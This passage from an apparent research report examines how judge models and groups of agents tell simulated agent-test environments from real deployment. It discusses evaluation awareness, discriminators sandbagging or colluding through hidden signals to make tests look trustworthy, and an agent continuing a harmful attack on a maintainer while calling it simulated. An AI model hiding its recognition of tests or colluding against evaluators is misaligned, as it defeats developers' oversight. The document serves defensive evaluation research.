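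One influential member can be especially harmful, because the group loses the gain from voting if the others defer to it. If four discriminators defer to a fifth that is right 60% of the time, the group is also right 60% of the time. In the same experiments, describing another agent as having a strong record on similar questions shifted the models' preferences more than calling it a professor did. Deferring to a good record can be useful, but a discriminator that earned its record on chatbot transcripts may not be especially good at judging a shared calendar. A member could also mislead the others deliberately, and collusion among discriminators would make that harder to catch.

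Theorists disagree about whether debate should help. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats each round as an update in which agents count the answers they have read. Under its assumptions, an agent's expected accuracy stays the same from one round to the next (the martingale property). Debate leads about as many groups to the right answer as away from it, so the benefit comes from the vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote when agents use one another's responses to infer an underlying concept.

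The results seem to differ largely according to whether messages give their readers new information. Copies of a model that have all read the same trace can offer one another little except opinions. Discriminators that have seen different things can share facts, so the neutral result is weaker evidence that discussion would not help them. In *MADIAVE* (2025), debate slightly helped agents infer properties of products from pictures and text. Two agents that debated for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote over ten separate attempts, which used the same number of model calls.

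*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) tested groups of agents on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy fell slightly when agents talked for more rounds before voting, and rose slightly with more agents. In the pooling experiments of Li and colleagues, however, larger groups did worse. Both results could hold if extra members help average out mistakes but make it harder to bring scattered facts together. A group looking for joint faults might then do best with one member per view and a short, structured exchange.

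### Human groups

Some experiments with people come closer to a discriminator's task, because they ask a group to tell real material from fake. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 49 freelancers 14 three-paragraph news articles, each with one paragraph written by GPT-2 or GPT-3.5. Participants first tried to identify that paragraph on their own, then discussed the same articles by text chat in groups of two or three and answered again individually.

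Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8%, where guessing would give 33%. In half of the groups, a chatbot asked questions to encourage discussion, and accuracy in those groups rose from 48.9% to 57.4%. The difference between groups with and without the chatbot could easily be due to chance. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the articles a second time, which everyone did in the group stage.

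In *Thinking together*, a study of how people recognise fake news, participants judged more accurately after a short group discussion than they had beforehand, and more accurately than when they had extra time to think alone. So for people, at least in this task, the benefit of discussion doesn't come only from having more time to think.

*Group discussion improves lie detection* (Klein and Epley, 2015) found a similar effect in people trying to spot lies. Groups were better than individuals at recognising lies and no worse at recognising truths, so they had not simply become more suspicious. ScienceAlert puts the improvement at about 8% for white lies and 4% for lies with money at stake. Klein and Epley attributed the improvement to the discussion itself, because statistically pooling individual opinions did not produce it.

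That seems to conflict with the speech experiment, where averaging separate answers brought a very large gain. But individuals recognised synthetic speech fairly well, so the answers being averaged were already fairly accurate, whereas people are barely better than chance at spotting lies.

None of this shows that language models would benefit in the same way. Two people who read the same article may notice different things because they know and expect different things. Copies of one model are more likely to notice the same things, which may be why Batra and colleagues saw so little benefit from their debates. The human results are better evidence for a panel of dissimilar judges than for a panel of copies. But the participants all had the same material, so the results concern judgement and argument and don't show how well a group would combine four different views of an office.

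### Agents that act before they answer

An agent in the running world can look for evidence, so its maximum advantage is the highest TV that any available strategy produces. Continuing its ordinary work is one of those strategies, so the freedom to investigate can raise this maximum but can't lower it.

Communication can greatly increase the discriminators' advantage. In the weekly call example, comparing two made-up calendars gave an advantage of only 0.18. The agents could instead create a fact that is hard to guess. The client agent writes a random four-digit number in a shared note and asks the planning agent to read it back. If the simulation makes up each agent's documents separately, the planning agent will see the right number about once in 10,000 tries, so the advantage rises to almost 1. If the simulator remembers what each agent wrote but doesn't pass it on to the other, the client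 agent can't detect the failure alone, because it would find its own note unchanged.

Investigation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In simulated runs for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, models spent several turns gathering information about the maintainer of a piece of software and about their surroundings. Mythos 5 never said the maintainer was real. The other models did in most samples, which was wrong because the runs were simulated.

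Mythos 5's answers may not have reflected better detection either. The longer it continued an attack that would have harmed the maintainer, the more often it said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated. The attack may have influenced this belief, since an agent that has already acted as though nobody could be hurt might be biased when judging whether anyone could.

Agents can also mistake the real world for a simulation. *Trilemma* mentions an incident report by the UK institute in which agents on the real internet repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation, and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. A group that called every world simulated would be right every time if it investigated only simulated worlds, so its advantage can be measured only if it investigates real ones too.

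That makes acting groups hard to test. They need a live company in which to try the same things, while a discriminator that reads traces needs only a company's stored logs. Their tests could also do harm there, for instance if a human employee relied on a calendar entry that two agents had invented. Researchers could limit the group to harmless tests in both worlds, such as reading a clock twice or leaving numbers in a note that only the agents open, but the resulting score would cover only those tests.

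### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which discriminators talk to one another about whether a shared world is simulated. *Trilemma* comes closest, but nobody asked its agents for a verdict. What follows is therefore a proposal.

The experiment would use whole runs of the four-agent company and whole days from a real one, with four traces from each. Four discriminators would judge every run under each of four conditions.

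| | No messages | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All four read the same view | Baseline for one view | Shows whether argument alone helps |
| Each reads a different view | Shows what separate views reveal | Shows whether members combine their evidence |

In the top row, discussion can't add evidence because the discriminators have all read the same thing. If discussion helps much more in the bottom row, the extra gain probably comes from combining views. Running a joint-trace judge on the same runs would show whether a single model could find the evidence without any need for communication.

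All conditions should use the same total compute. Four members who each read one trace take in about as much text as one judge who reads all four, but their discussion uses extra compute. The members who work alone and the joint-trace judge should get the same extra amount to review their evidence, much as in the reflection control of Batra and colleagues. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of discussion could come from longer thinking.

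Every member should give a private verdict before the discussion and another after it. Researchers could then count how many members changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which they couldn't do with only a single group verdict.

Picking the highest scorer after the fact overstates the best single member's ability, because the top score is partly luck. If four members have the same true advantage of 0.30 and independent errors, and each judges 50 simulated and 50 real runs, the highest score would average about 0.40. A group with a true advantage of 0.40 would then appear no better than its best member. Researchers should choose the best member on one half of the runs and compare it with the group on the other half.

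The real-versus-real control matters more for groups than for single judges. Members who compare notes will find stale calendars and confused colleagues in real logs too, and may persuade one another that these prove the world is simulated. Researchers should also measure, before and after discussion, how often the group calls real runs simulated. If that rate climbs from 10% to 40%, discussion is making the members more suspicious, even if it also improves their accuracy on simulated runs.

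Researchers could plant a fault to test whether the group can find a joint cue at all. They could copy some real runs and change the owner of one ticket throughout a single agent's trace, so that each trace still looks ordinary by itself. Members who see only one view should stay near chance on these runs, and the joint-trace judge should do better. If the talking group also misses the planted fault, its failure to recognise the simulated company is weak evidence that the company is realistic.

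Real logs from a company run by four agents may not be available for some time, so a first version could compare two simulations, one with a server that stores the shared state and one in which a language model makes up each agent's tool results. This would show whether groups of discriminators can detect a known joint fault and how much they need to communicate to do it, though it would not measure realism.

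### Prompted groups and working groups

The argument for testing groups is that deployed agents talk to each other. If the agents in a simulated company could work out together that the company was simulated, questioning each of them separately would give false reassurance.

The single views already contain some of that communication, though. When the client agent announces in the channel that a call has moved to two o'clock, the message appears in the trace of every agent that reads it. A discriminator with the planning agent's trace can compare the announcement with that agent's calendar. The group test adds conversation about whether the world is real, which working agents may never have.

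A fair objection is that a prompted group looks for signs that working agents would ignore. An agent with a deadline has no reason to ask a colleague to read back a random number. Even on its own, Opus 4.6 recognised far more evaluations when asked than it mentioned unprompted. The difference could be larger for groups, because several agents would have to become suspicious, say so and take one another's suspicions seriously.

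Some evidence suggests that agents would share their suspicions. In *Trilemma*, agents that doubted a colleague's honesty made 62% of those doubts public on Slack, raised 18% only with the employee they worked for, and gave no outward sign of the other 20%. However, doubts about a colleague bear directly on the work, and an agent may see less point in saying that the office itself might be fake.

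A prompted group is best treated as a test of what agents could discover if they tried, which is the right test for capable agents that might deliberately check their surroundings before misbehaving. It probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary agents busy with their tasks, so researchers should also look at whether suspicion spreads without prompting. The full records of *Trilemma* are public, so researchers could start by checking whether an agent became more likely to suspect a test after a colleague voiced a doubt. All five agents in each run used the same model, so two of them might grow suspicious for the same reason without influencing each other. To check for influence, a researcher could restart a run from just before the message that voiced the doubt, leave that message out, and see whether the second agent still became suspicious.

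## How discriminators are gamed and misled

A discriminator's score can be wrong even when researchers calculate it correctly. Builders may tune a simulation to fool one judge, and a judge may conceal what it notices. The order of the traces and accidental differences in how researchers collected them can also change a verdict. The collection differences usually make a simulation look less realistic than it is, while the other problems tend to make it look more realistic.

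### Tuning a simulation against a judge

Builders can keep changing a simulation until a discriminator no longer recognises it as one. Critique refinement, which Ahlqvist and colleagues used to raise win rates on matched coding tasks, applies this process to every move Petri's auditor makes.

The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or the result of a command. A copy of the target model reads the conversation so far, the draft and the instructions for the test, then suggests how to make the draft look more like deployment. The auditor writes a revised version. Another copy of the target compares the two versions in context and picks the one that looks more real, which is then compared with the next revision. In the main experiment, the auditor revised each of four drafts twice, and the four winning versions were then compared in a knockout. The target being tested saw only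 the final winner. Each turn took 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons, which made an audit about 18 to 29 times as expensive as an ordinary one.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 149 test scenarios on four models, and each model compared its own audits with 40 real transcripts. The table adds the lower bound on total variation distance (TV) that each win rate implies, ignoring sampling error.

| Model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | TV at least, ordinary Petri | TV at least, critique refinement |
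|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.32 |

All four models recognised the refined audits less often, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified them in more than 90% of pairs.

Most of the improvement came from the critiques. On Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, whereas choosing the best of several drafts without critique barely raised it. Flaws identified in a critique can be fixed in the next draft, so corrections accumulate. Drafts written without critiques tend to repeat the same flaws.

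The audits also became worse tests. Two judge models scored how faithfully each audit followed its instructions, from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other three models. Few real conversations give an agent a chance to commit fraud or resist shutdown, so one way to make an audit look real is to leave the test out. In a few refined audits of GPT-5.5, the test never started because the agent did routine work until it ran out of turns.

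Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the larger loss to GPT-5.5's critiques. In the ten scenarios most prone to the problem, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as agent, critic or selector, one role at a time. The audits followed their instructions again only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques referred to the specific aim of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to give feedback on high-stakes actions, which probably preserved some tests but made them less realistic.

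The method already included safeguards against this. The critic sees the test's instructions because without them it tends to treat any hostile message as unrealistic and push the auditor towards bland conversation. The auditor also receives a reminder halfway through to carry out the test. Even with these safeguards, some loss remained on every model.

Builders who tune for realism should therefore report how often the intended test still takes place. The win rates still rose when Ahlqvist and colleagues counted only scenarios where adherence had fallen by at most half a point on its original ten-point scale. But an audit can follow its instructions and still become milder. According to judge models, the refined audits showed less open harmful intent and less pressure to act, and they were more detailed and built up more slowly. Some of the gain probably comes from weaker task-driven cues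 rather than better surroundings.

### Held-out judges and held-out traces

In critique refinement, the same model criticises the drafts, picks the winners and judges the finished audits. If that model overestimates how often real users make typos, the auditor will add typos and the win rate will rise, even though the conversation has become less realistic.

This matters less if the builders want to test only that model, but a different model or a later version may not share the mistaken belief about typos.

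A held-out discriminator, which played no part in building or tuning the simulation, gives a fairer measurement. Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge coding audits that Opus 4.8 had helped to refine, and vice versa. Critique refinement still raised the win rate in both cases, though the size of the gain depended on the judge. So refinement had not merely fitted the audits to the quirks of one model. It may still have fitted them to errors that both models make, since models from different developers share many of their mistakes.

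The agents' own remarks also suggest a real improvement. An annotator rated 65 transcripts for openly expressed suspicion, mostly without knowing which method had produced them. Suspicion was lower under critique refinement in 31 of 52 matched comparisons and higher in four. If no judge model had flagged a transcript, the matching counted it as free of suspicion. The agents were working on tasks and nobody had asked them to look for a simulation, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of the win-rate question. Milder tasks may explain part of the difference, though.

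Builders can also overfit to a particular set of real traces. In another experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor go back and try a scenario several ways, then picked the version that won most often against real transcripts. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen versions won 25.8% of comparisons when scored against the same transcripts used to choose them. Against different transcripts, they won 17.6%, still well above the 8.9% for ordinary audits. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for ordinary audits, so nearly all the apparent gain came from chance in the selection.

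A judge is no longer held out once builders use its scores to decide what to change. If they consult it after every revision, they are tuning against it too, only more slowly. They could reserve one judge and one set of real logs for a single final measurement, preferably made by someone outside the team. A team with only 25 real sessions, though, would have few to set aside.

In a shared world, tuning could also make each agent's view more convincing while making the joint trace easier to recognise as simulated, because the critic in these experiments reads only what one agent sees. In the four-agent company, it might approve a message that looks natural to the client agent but contradicts what the planning agent read an hour earlier. At least one held-out discriminator should therefore read the joint trace.

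### Retraining the discriminator

Builders can also retrain the discriminator as the simulation improves. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) did this for simulated users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot. It started with a language model trained on real sessions to write the user's side of a conversation. A smaller model, the discriminator, then learned to tell real sessions from simulated ones and estimated after each user message how likely the session was to be real.

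The simulator's reward for a message depends on how the message changes that estimate. If p(t) is the estimated probability after message t, the reward is

log[p(t)/(1 − p(t))] − log[p(t−1)/(1 − p(t−1))].

A message that makes the session look less real has a negative reward. For the messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator wrote eight alternatives. Zhu and colleagues then trained the simulator to favour the best alternative over a worse one, using only pairs in which one message made the session look more real and the other made it look less real. Before the next round, they trained a new discriminator on sessions from the improved simulator.

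A simulator that trains continuously against one fixed discriminator may find wording that scores well without being realistic. Zhu and colleagues argue that their separate rounds prevent this. The rounds may make it less likely, because each new discriminator learns from sessions that contain the wording that fooled the last one. But they don't seem to rule it out, because every training pair still depends on a discriminator's scores.

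Over three rounds, the discriminators became much less accurate. After ten turns of conversation, the correlation between their verdicts and the truth was 0.80 for the original simulator and 0.34 for the last one. After a single turn, the correlation was only 0.24 even for the original simulator, so most of the evidence lay in how a conversation developed.

Four members of the team also looked at pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. They were right 67% of the time with the original simulator and 55% of the time with the last. They already knew the simulators' habits and learned the correct answer after each pair, which should have made them hard to fool. But each version had only 100 pairs, so the 12-point fall could be chance. With the last simulator, they did little better than guessing on sessions that a small trained model could still partly separate,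 so a human check alone would have made the simulator look better than it was.

Better evidence comes from a test that did not involve the discriminator. Zhu and colleagues compared how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes with real users and with simulated ones. The correlation between the two failure rates rose from 0.53 with the original simulator to 0.82 after two rounds, and was 0.78 after three. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 14 chatbots. Another language model labelled the failures, and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of those it flagged, though its errors affected both the real and simulated results. Even so, if the simulator had only learned to fool its discriminator, there would be no reason to expect it to predict failures better.

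Retraining needs far more data than most realism measurements have used. Each discriminator was trained on 1,600 sessions and tested on 400 more. All of them started from the same small language model, so a new one may have missed the same things as its predecessors.

### Discriminators that underperform on purpose

A discriminator may recognise a simulation but call it real. A model could do this to make its developers trust an ineffective test. The developers would then take its good behaviour in the test as evidence of good behaviour in deployment.

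Critique refinement gives such a model more influence, because copies of the model under test help to write the test. These copies could steer the auditor towards a private signal, such as an odd file name, that tells the agent it is in a simulation, and then rate the finished audit as highly realistic. A held-out discriminator might miss the signal, because it wouldn't know what the file name meant.

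Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their method creates an opportunity for collusion. They did not investigate it, because they expect researchers to be able to discover collusion in current and near-future models. They saw no reasoning that pointed towards collusion, which is some reassurance, but the selecting copies answered without written reasoning, so there was little to inspect at that step. A model may also signal without explaining the signal, as the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained did with its section sign.

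Crude underperformance is fairly easy to detect. A model has to know the right answer to give the wrong one every time, and its accuracy will fall well below chance. A model that guesses on 100 pairs will get 35 or fewer right less than 1% of the time. A low score can also come from an honest mistake, for instance if the model thinks real coding sessions look like tests. A careful model would avoid suspicion by answering at random.

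Researchers can check whether a discriminator still recognises simulated runs by including some they know are simulated. For example, they might use runs from an old version of the simulation that the discriminator used to recognise nine times out of ten. If it now recognises only half of them, its failure to recognise the new version is little evidence that the new version resembles deployment.

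The fakes are hard to choose. If they are obviously worse than the other runs, a model could catch them to look competent and deliberately underperform on everything else. If they closely resemble the new simulated runs, researchers may not know whether an honest discriminator should catch them. Planting faults of several sizes, such as a meeting that is off by five minutes, an hour or a day, is a reasonable compromise. An honest discriminator should do gradually worse as the faults get smaller. A sudden drop to chance once the fakes are about as realistic as the new simulation would be suspicious, though a model that understood the check could imitate a gradual decline.

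Judges from other developers provide another check, because collusion between copies of one model is less likely to extend to a model that another company trained. If the other model recognises the simulation easily and the original does not, researchers should find out why. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, since both may honestly miss the same cue. A small classifier trained on labelled traces also helps, because there is no apparent reason it would underperform deliberately.

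When discriminators can talk to each other, one can mislead the rest, or several can agree on a false verdict. Researchers could plant a contradiction that only one member can see in full, then check whether that member tells the others. They could also collect each member's verdict privately before the discussion. If three of four members recognise the simulation on their own but the group declares it real, the discussion caused the failure, whether through honest persuasion or collusion.

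A discriminator can also underperform because it refuses to rate some scenarios, without trying to hide its ability. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had two models rate the content of 893 audits, Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly because they dealt with weapons or hacking. If a discriminator refuses the most dangerous scenarios and researchers drop them, the score covers only the tamer ones. For their main measures, Ahlqvist and colleagues dropped the same scenarios under every method, which makes the comparison between methods fair but still leaves those scenarios out of the results.

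### When the order changes the answer

An honest judge can give different verdicts on the same two traces if researchers swap their order. In 2026, Menon, a researcher in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, measured how much this affects the realism win rate. Petri produced five transcripts in which an agent learned of its own shutdown and five in which it discovered that a system was monitoring it. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 compared each transcript with ten real conversations about technical work, three times in each order.

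Both judges tended to rate the second transcript as more realistic. Moving the simulated transcript from first to second position raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but described it as genuine research work when it came second.

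The usual remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. This keeps either trace from benefiting from its position, but the average still includes choices the judge made by position. Suppose a judge picks the second trace in 40% of pairs, whichever order they are shown in, and gets the rest right. The simulated trace wins 40% of pairs when it comes second and none when it comes first, so its average win rate is 20%. A judge that always picked the second trace would give every simulation, however bad, a win rate of 50%.

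Menon also asked the judges to rate each transcript by itself, from 0 to 10. Averaged over three ratings, no simulated transcript scored higher than any real one, so based on the ratings, simulated transcripts should never win a paired comparison. But when the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, simulated transcripts won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

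Position bias probably explains only part of the gap. By the simple calculation above, shifts of 30 to 43 points would give Sonnet 4.5 a win rate of 15% to 22% if it made no other mistakes. The corresponding figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5% to 4.5%, which is closer to what Menon observed. Sonnet 4.5 apparently became less sure of its judgement in some other way when it had to read two long transcripts.

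This could badly mislead a builder. A win rate of 45% implies only that TV is at least 0.05, which sounds like an excellent simulation, but the same judge easily told the simulation from deployment when it read one transcript at a time.

Single ratings are not always better, since Kissane and colleagues found them unreliable for real Claude Code sessions. The two experiments used different real transcripts and asked the question differently. Menon removed the references to testing and asked only whether a transcript was synthetic. The sample was also small, with two judges from one developer. Researchers should use both formats and investigate when the results disagree. For pairs, they should also report how often the verdict changed with the order, because a 45% win rate means something different if most verdicts flipped.

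The order of material in a transcript can also affect a judge's verdict. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed their judges structured files with separate parts for the conversation, the system prompt and the tools. Putting the conversation last instead of first changed the win rates, especially for Opus 4.7, but running the agent in real coding software improved realism either way. With a joint trace, researchers must also choose the order of the agents. A judge that paid most attention to the last trace might catch a fault in the accounts agent's log if that log came last, but miss the same fault in the client agent's. Four traces can be ordered in 24 ways, which is too many to try on every run, but researchers could pick an order at random each time.

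### Shortcuts in the records

A discriminator can succeed by detecting differences in how researchers collected the traces rather than in how the two worlds behaved. If every real log dates from March and every simulated one from September, the date alone gives an advantage of 1, even if the simulation is otherwise perfect.

| Shortcut | How it arises | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Simulated runs stop after a fixed number of turns | Match the lengths, or see how well length alone separates the sets |
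| Dates | Researchers collect the two sets months apart | Shift the dates in both sets to the same period |
| File formats | Two programs save the same events differently | Convert both sets with one program |
| Redaction marks | Researchers remove names only from real logs | Apply the same redaction to both sets |
| Model versions | Real logs come from an older agent | Run the same model in both worlds |
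| Topics | Real users do routine work while simulated ones raise dilemmas | Match the tasks |

An agent at work usually wouldn't see these clues. Redaction marks, for example, appear only after the work is over, so they can't reveal a simulation to an agent inside it. But if simulated colleagues write longer messages than human colleagues do, the agent can notice, and the discriminator is right to use the difference.

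The remedies can remove real evidence along with the shortcut. Cutting all messages to the same length, for example, would hide the talkative colleagues. Menon had a similar problem when limiting simulated transcripts to 75,000 characters, because a cut could have removed the shutdown alert and made a transcript look more realistic than it was. A manual check confirmed that the important parts were still there.

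Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that length could explain some of their low win rates too. Audits in which the auditor tried several approaches produced transcripts that were on average three to five times as long as ordinary ones. A simple check is to measure how well word count alone separates the two sets. If word count and the discriminator both reach an AUROC of 0.80, the discriminator may be detecting only length.

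Researchers can also delete a feature from both sets and run the discriminator again. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this with the system prompts, tool descriptions and reminders taken from real coding software. Most of the improvement in realism remained without this text, but for Gemini 3.5 Flash it disappeared, so the judge had apparently relied on the genuine text rather than on what the simulator wrote. The text is still part of a realistic environment, since the agent sees it while it works. But a builder who looked only at the full transcripts could wrongly conclude that the rest of the simulation had improved.

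Redaction can also change what a simulator learns. Zhu and colleagues removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details from real conversations before training on them. If such a procedure leaves gaps or placeholder words, a simulator trained on the result will presumably reproduce them. The discriminator can then no longer use these marks as a shortcut, but only because the simulator imitates edited records and leaves a gap or placeholder where a real person would have given a name.

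A trained discriminator may also learn to recognise particular people. Ahlqvist and colleagues drew their coding sessions from a pool of about 3,000 donated by four research fellows. A classifier trained on some of these sessions and tested on others might succeed by learning the fellows' writing habits. To avoid this, researchers should put all the sessions from one person or company in either the training set or the test set, though with only four people, each set would cover very few of them.

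Joint traces have shortcuts of their own, such as the number of agents. Suppose the simulated company always has four agents, while the real one has four on 80% of days and five on the rest. A discriminator that only counts agents then has an advantage of 0.20. Researchers can compare only four-agent days with four-agent runs, but the score then won't cover days with five agents.

The way researchers merge the logs is harder to control. A simulation can save every event to one file in the order they happened. A real company may keep separate records for the chat channel, the calendar and the task board, which somebody has to combine afterwards. A message that four agents read might appear once in the simulated file and four times in the real one. Events with the same timestamp may be sorted alphabetically in one file and by order of arrival in the other. A discriminator could use these differences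 to tell the files apart without learning anything about the office.

The best remedy is to export the simulated records separately, as a real company would, and merge both sets with the same program. Researchers can test that program by merging some real days in the company's usual way and others with the new program, then asking the discriminator to tell them apart. Any advantage it has must come from the merging or from chance.

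A shared program can still damage the evidence. Rounding all timestamps to the nearest minute removes a difference in format, but it may also hide that a reply came twenty seconds before the message it answered. Deleting duplicate messages may remove the only sign that two agents received different versions. Researchers should therefore plant a few contradictions in the separate logs before merging them and check that the discriminator can still find the contradictions in the merged log.

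## Reporting distinguishability as a number

Researchers have to turn the judge's verdicts into a number. Even with clean records and an honest judge, the same verdicts can make a simulation look good or bad, depending on which measure researchers use and how they count the runs.

### Four measures

| Measure | What the discriminator gives | Chance | Perfect separation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
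| Accuracy | A verdict on each trace | 50% on a balanced set | 100% | Changes with the mix of real and simulated traces |
| Advantage | A verdict on each trace | 0 | 1 | Depends on the threshold |
| AUROC | A score for each trace | 0.5 | 1 | Averages over thresholds that nobody would use |
| Realism win rate | A choice between two traces | 50% | 0%, or 100% with the labels reversed | Looks like a score to maximise |

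Advantage is usually the best choice when the discriminator gives verdicts. It subtracts the false alarm rate, does not depend on the mix of traces and is a lower bound on TV, apart from sampling error. On a balanced set, accuracy equals (1 + advantage)/2, so an accuracy of 58.5% and an advantage of 0.17 are the same result, although the first may sound much stronger.

When the discriminator gives scores, researchers can report AUROC together with the advantage at one threshold, which they should choose using separate runs. If the scores are pure noise and researchers pick the threshold that works best on the same 100 simulated and 100 real runs they use to measure the advantage, the measured advantage will average about 0.08, although the true figure is 0.

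Both measures can hide the fact that a discriminator is certain about a few runs. Kissane et al. suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% confident about whether it is in a test. For such a model, the important figure is the share of simulated runs it can recognise with almost no false alarms. Two simulations with a TV of 0.10 can differ greatly on this figure. If a tenth of simulated runs contain an impossible event, a discriminator can recognise that tenth with no false alarms. If the only cue is that colleagues reply at once in 55% of simulated runs and 45% of real ones, a discriminator that accepts false alarms on 1% of real runs can recognise only 1.2% of simulated ones.

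Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many real runs. Even if a discriminator raises no false alarms in 100 real runs, its true rate could be as high as 3%.

Kissane and colleagues recommend several measures, and found the win rate the most useful for improving a simulation step by step. That makes sense, because the win rate responds to small changes. Advantage is easier to interpret in a final claim about how well a discriminator separates the two worlds.

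### Why the target is 50%

A higher win rate is an improvement only up to 50%. Above that, the judge is telling the two sets apart again, but with the labels reversed.

In an appendix, Ahlqvist and colleagues describe the original version of critique refinement, which chose between drafts by the probability that the judge gave to "deployment". It raised the win rate from 3% to 11% on Opus 4.7, from 12% to 35% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 66% to 83% on Haiku 4.5. They count all three as gains in realism, but the rate moved closer to 50% on Opus and Sonnet and further from it on Haiku.

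Haiku 4.5 mistook the real conversation for the audit in 83% of pairs, so reversing its choices would identify the audit 83% of the time. Ignoring sampling error, the lower bound on total variation distance rose from 0.18 to 0.42.

One plausible explanation is that refinement pushed the audits towards Haiku's idea of a real conversation, which many real conversations do not match. Half of the reference set was WildChat conversations involving misuse or users in unusual situations, which some judges tend to mistake for tests. When Haiku compared re-created coding sessions with 50 real ones, the later version of critique refinement moved the win rate only from 46.9% to 51.4%. The tasks also differed, so the reference set may not explain the whole contrast.

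A win rate of 83% suggests that Haiku would seldom suspect a test, which might still please a builder. But the two sets still differ, and another model might use that difference to tell correctly which one is simulated. Researchers should therefore report how far the win rate is from 50%, and in which direction.

A win rate of exactly 50% doesn't guarantee that a judge sees no difference between real and simulated runs. Suppose the judge gives every real run a realism score between 4 and 6, but gives half of the simulated runs a 2 and the other half an 8. The simulated runs would win half of their pairs, but a rule that labels a run as simulated when its score falls outside 4 to 6 would have an advantage of 1. A plot of each run's win rate would reveal the difference, because the simulated runs would form two clusters.

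The right baseline may not be exactly 50%. In the experiment by Lim and Neo, ten real coding sessions won only 43% of their pairings with 30 other real sessions. The two sets were drawn from the same dataset under different rules. The ten came from a pool without known misbehaviour, spread across many projects, while a third of the other 30 contained misbehaviour. With only ten sessions, chance may also explain some of the gap.

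The simulated continuations of those ten sessions won 42%, which looks like a small but real shortfall against 50% but is almost nothing against 43%. With the same judge, audits that Petri had built from scratch won 29%, so the judge could recognise at least some simulations. Transcript length did not explain the result, since the continuations won 44% and the originals 45% after the researchers cut both to equal length.

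### When a win rate gives an AUROC

A judge's AUROC is the share of pairs it gets right if it in effect gives every trace a fixed score and names the higher-scoring trace in each pair as the test. This share equals one minus the win rate, with ties counted as half, so a win rate of 10% would correspond to an AUROC of 0.90.

This holds only if researchers pair the traces at random, or compare every simulated trace with every real one. If they match each pair by task, the result is an average of the AUROCs within each task. This average can be higher than the overall AUROC, because differences between tasks no longer affect the judge's comparisons.

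The order of the traces must not affect the choice either. Position bias makes AUROC look too low, even if each pair appears in both orders. In Menon's experiment, Sonnet 4.5's separate ratings implied an AUROC of about 1, apart from ties, but its paired choices would have suggested 0.55 to 0.72.

Finally, the judge's choices must be consistent enough to fit a single scale, and Ahlqvist and colleagues found that they sometimes are not. They compared ordinary Petri with a version that runs the agent inside real coding software, using Opus 4.7 as agent and judge. Ordinary Petri did slightly better against the original sessions, winning 15.8% of pairs compared with 13.6% for the other version. But when the judge compared the two simulations directly, it preferred the version with real software 59.2% of the time.

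They also looked for such reversals on individual tasks and found 13 in 250 comparisons. In every case, ordinary Petri beat the real session in one order and lost in the other, while the other version lost in both. Some of the 13 may therefore reflect position bias rather than an inconsistency in what the judge considers realistic. Either way, a researcher who wants an AUROC should ask for separate scores and calculate it from those.

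Converting a win rate into a lower bound on TV is safer than converting it into an AUROC. The bound holds even if the judge is inconsistent, because no method of choosing within random pairs does better than the likelihood ratio.

### A worked report

Suppose the builders of the four-agent company have 100 simulated runs and 100 real ones, each covering a working day. A discriminator reads the planning agent's trace from each run and judges whether the run was simulated or real.

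| | Verdict "simulated" | Verdict "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 62 | 38 |
| Real runs | 45 | 55 |

The advantage is 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17. The accuracy is (62 + 55)/200, or 58.5%.

Builders should always report the share of simulated runs that the discriminator called simulated together with the share of real days it called simulated. Reporting only that it recognised 62% of simulated runs would make the simulation seem to fail most of the time. But the discriminator also called 45% of real days simulated, so much of that 62% reflects a general tendency to call things simulated. Reporting only that 38% of simulated runs passed as real would mislead in the other direction, because only 55% of real days did. Souly and colleagues collected both rates when they asked models about finished sessions, so the advantage in their experiment is the first rate minus the second.

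With 100 runs in each set, chance could easily shift the result. The standard error of the advantage is

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.070.

The 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 0.03 to 0.31. The discriminator can probably tell the two worlds apart to some degree, but its true advantage might be anywhere from too small to matter to nearly twice the measured value.

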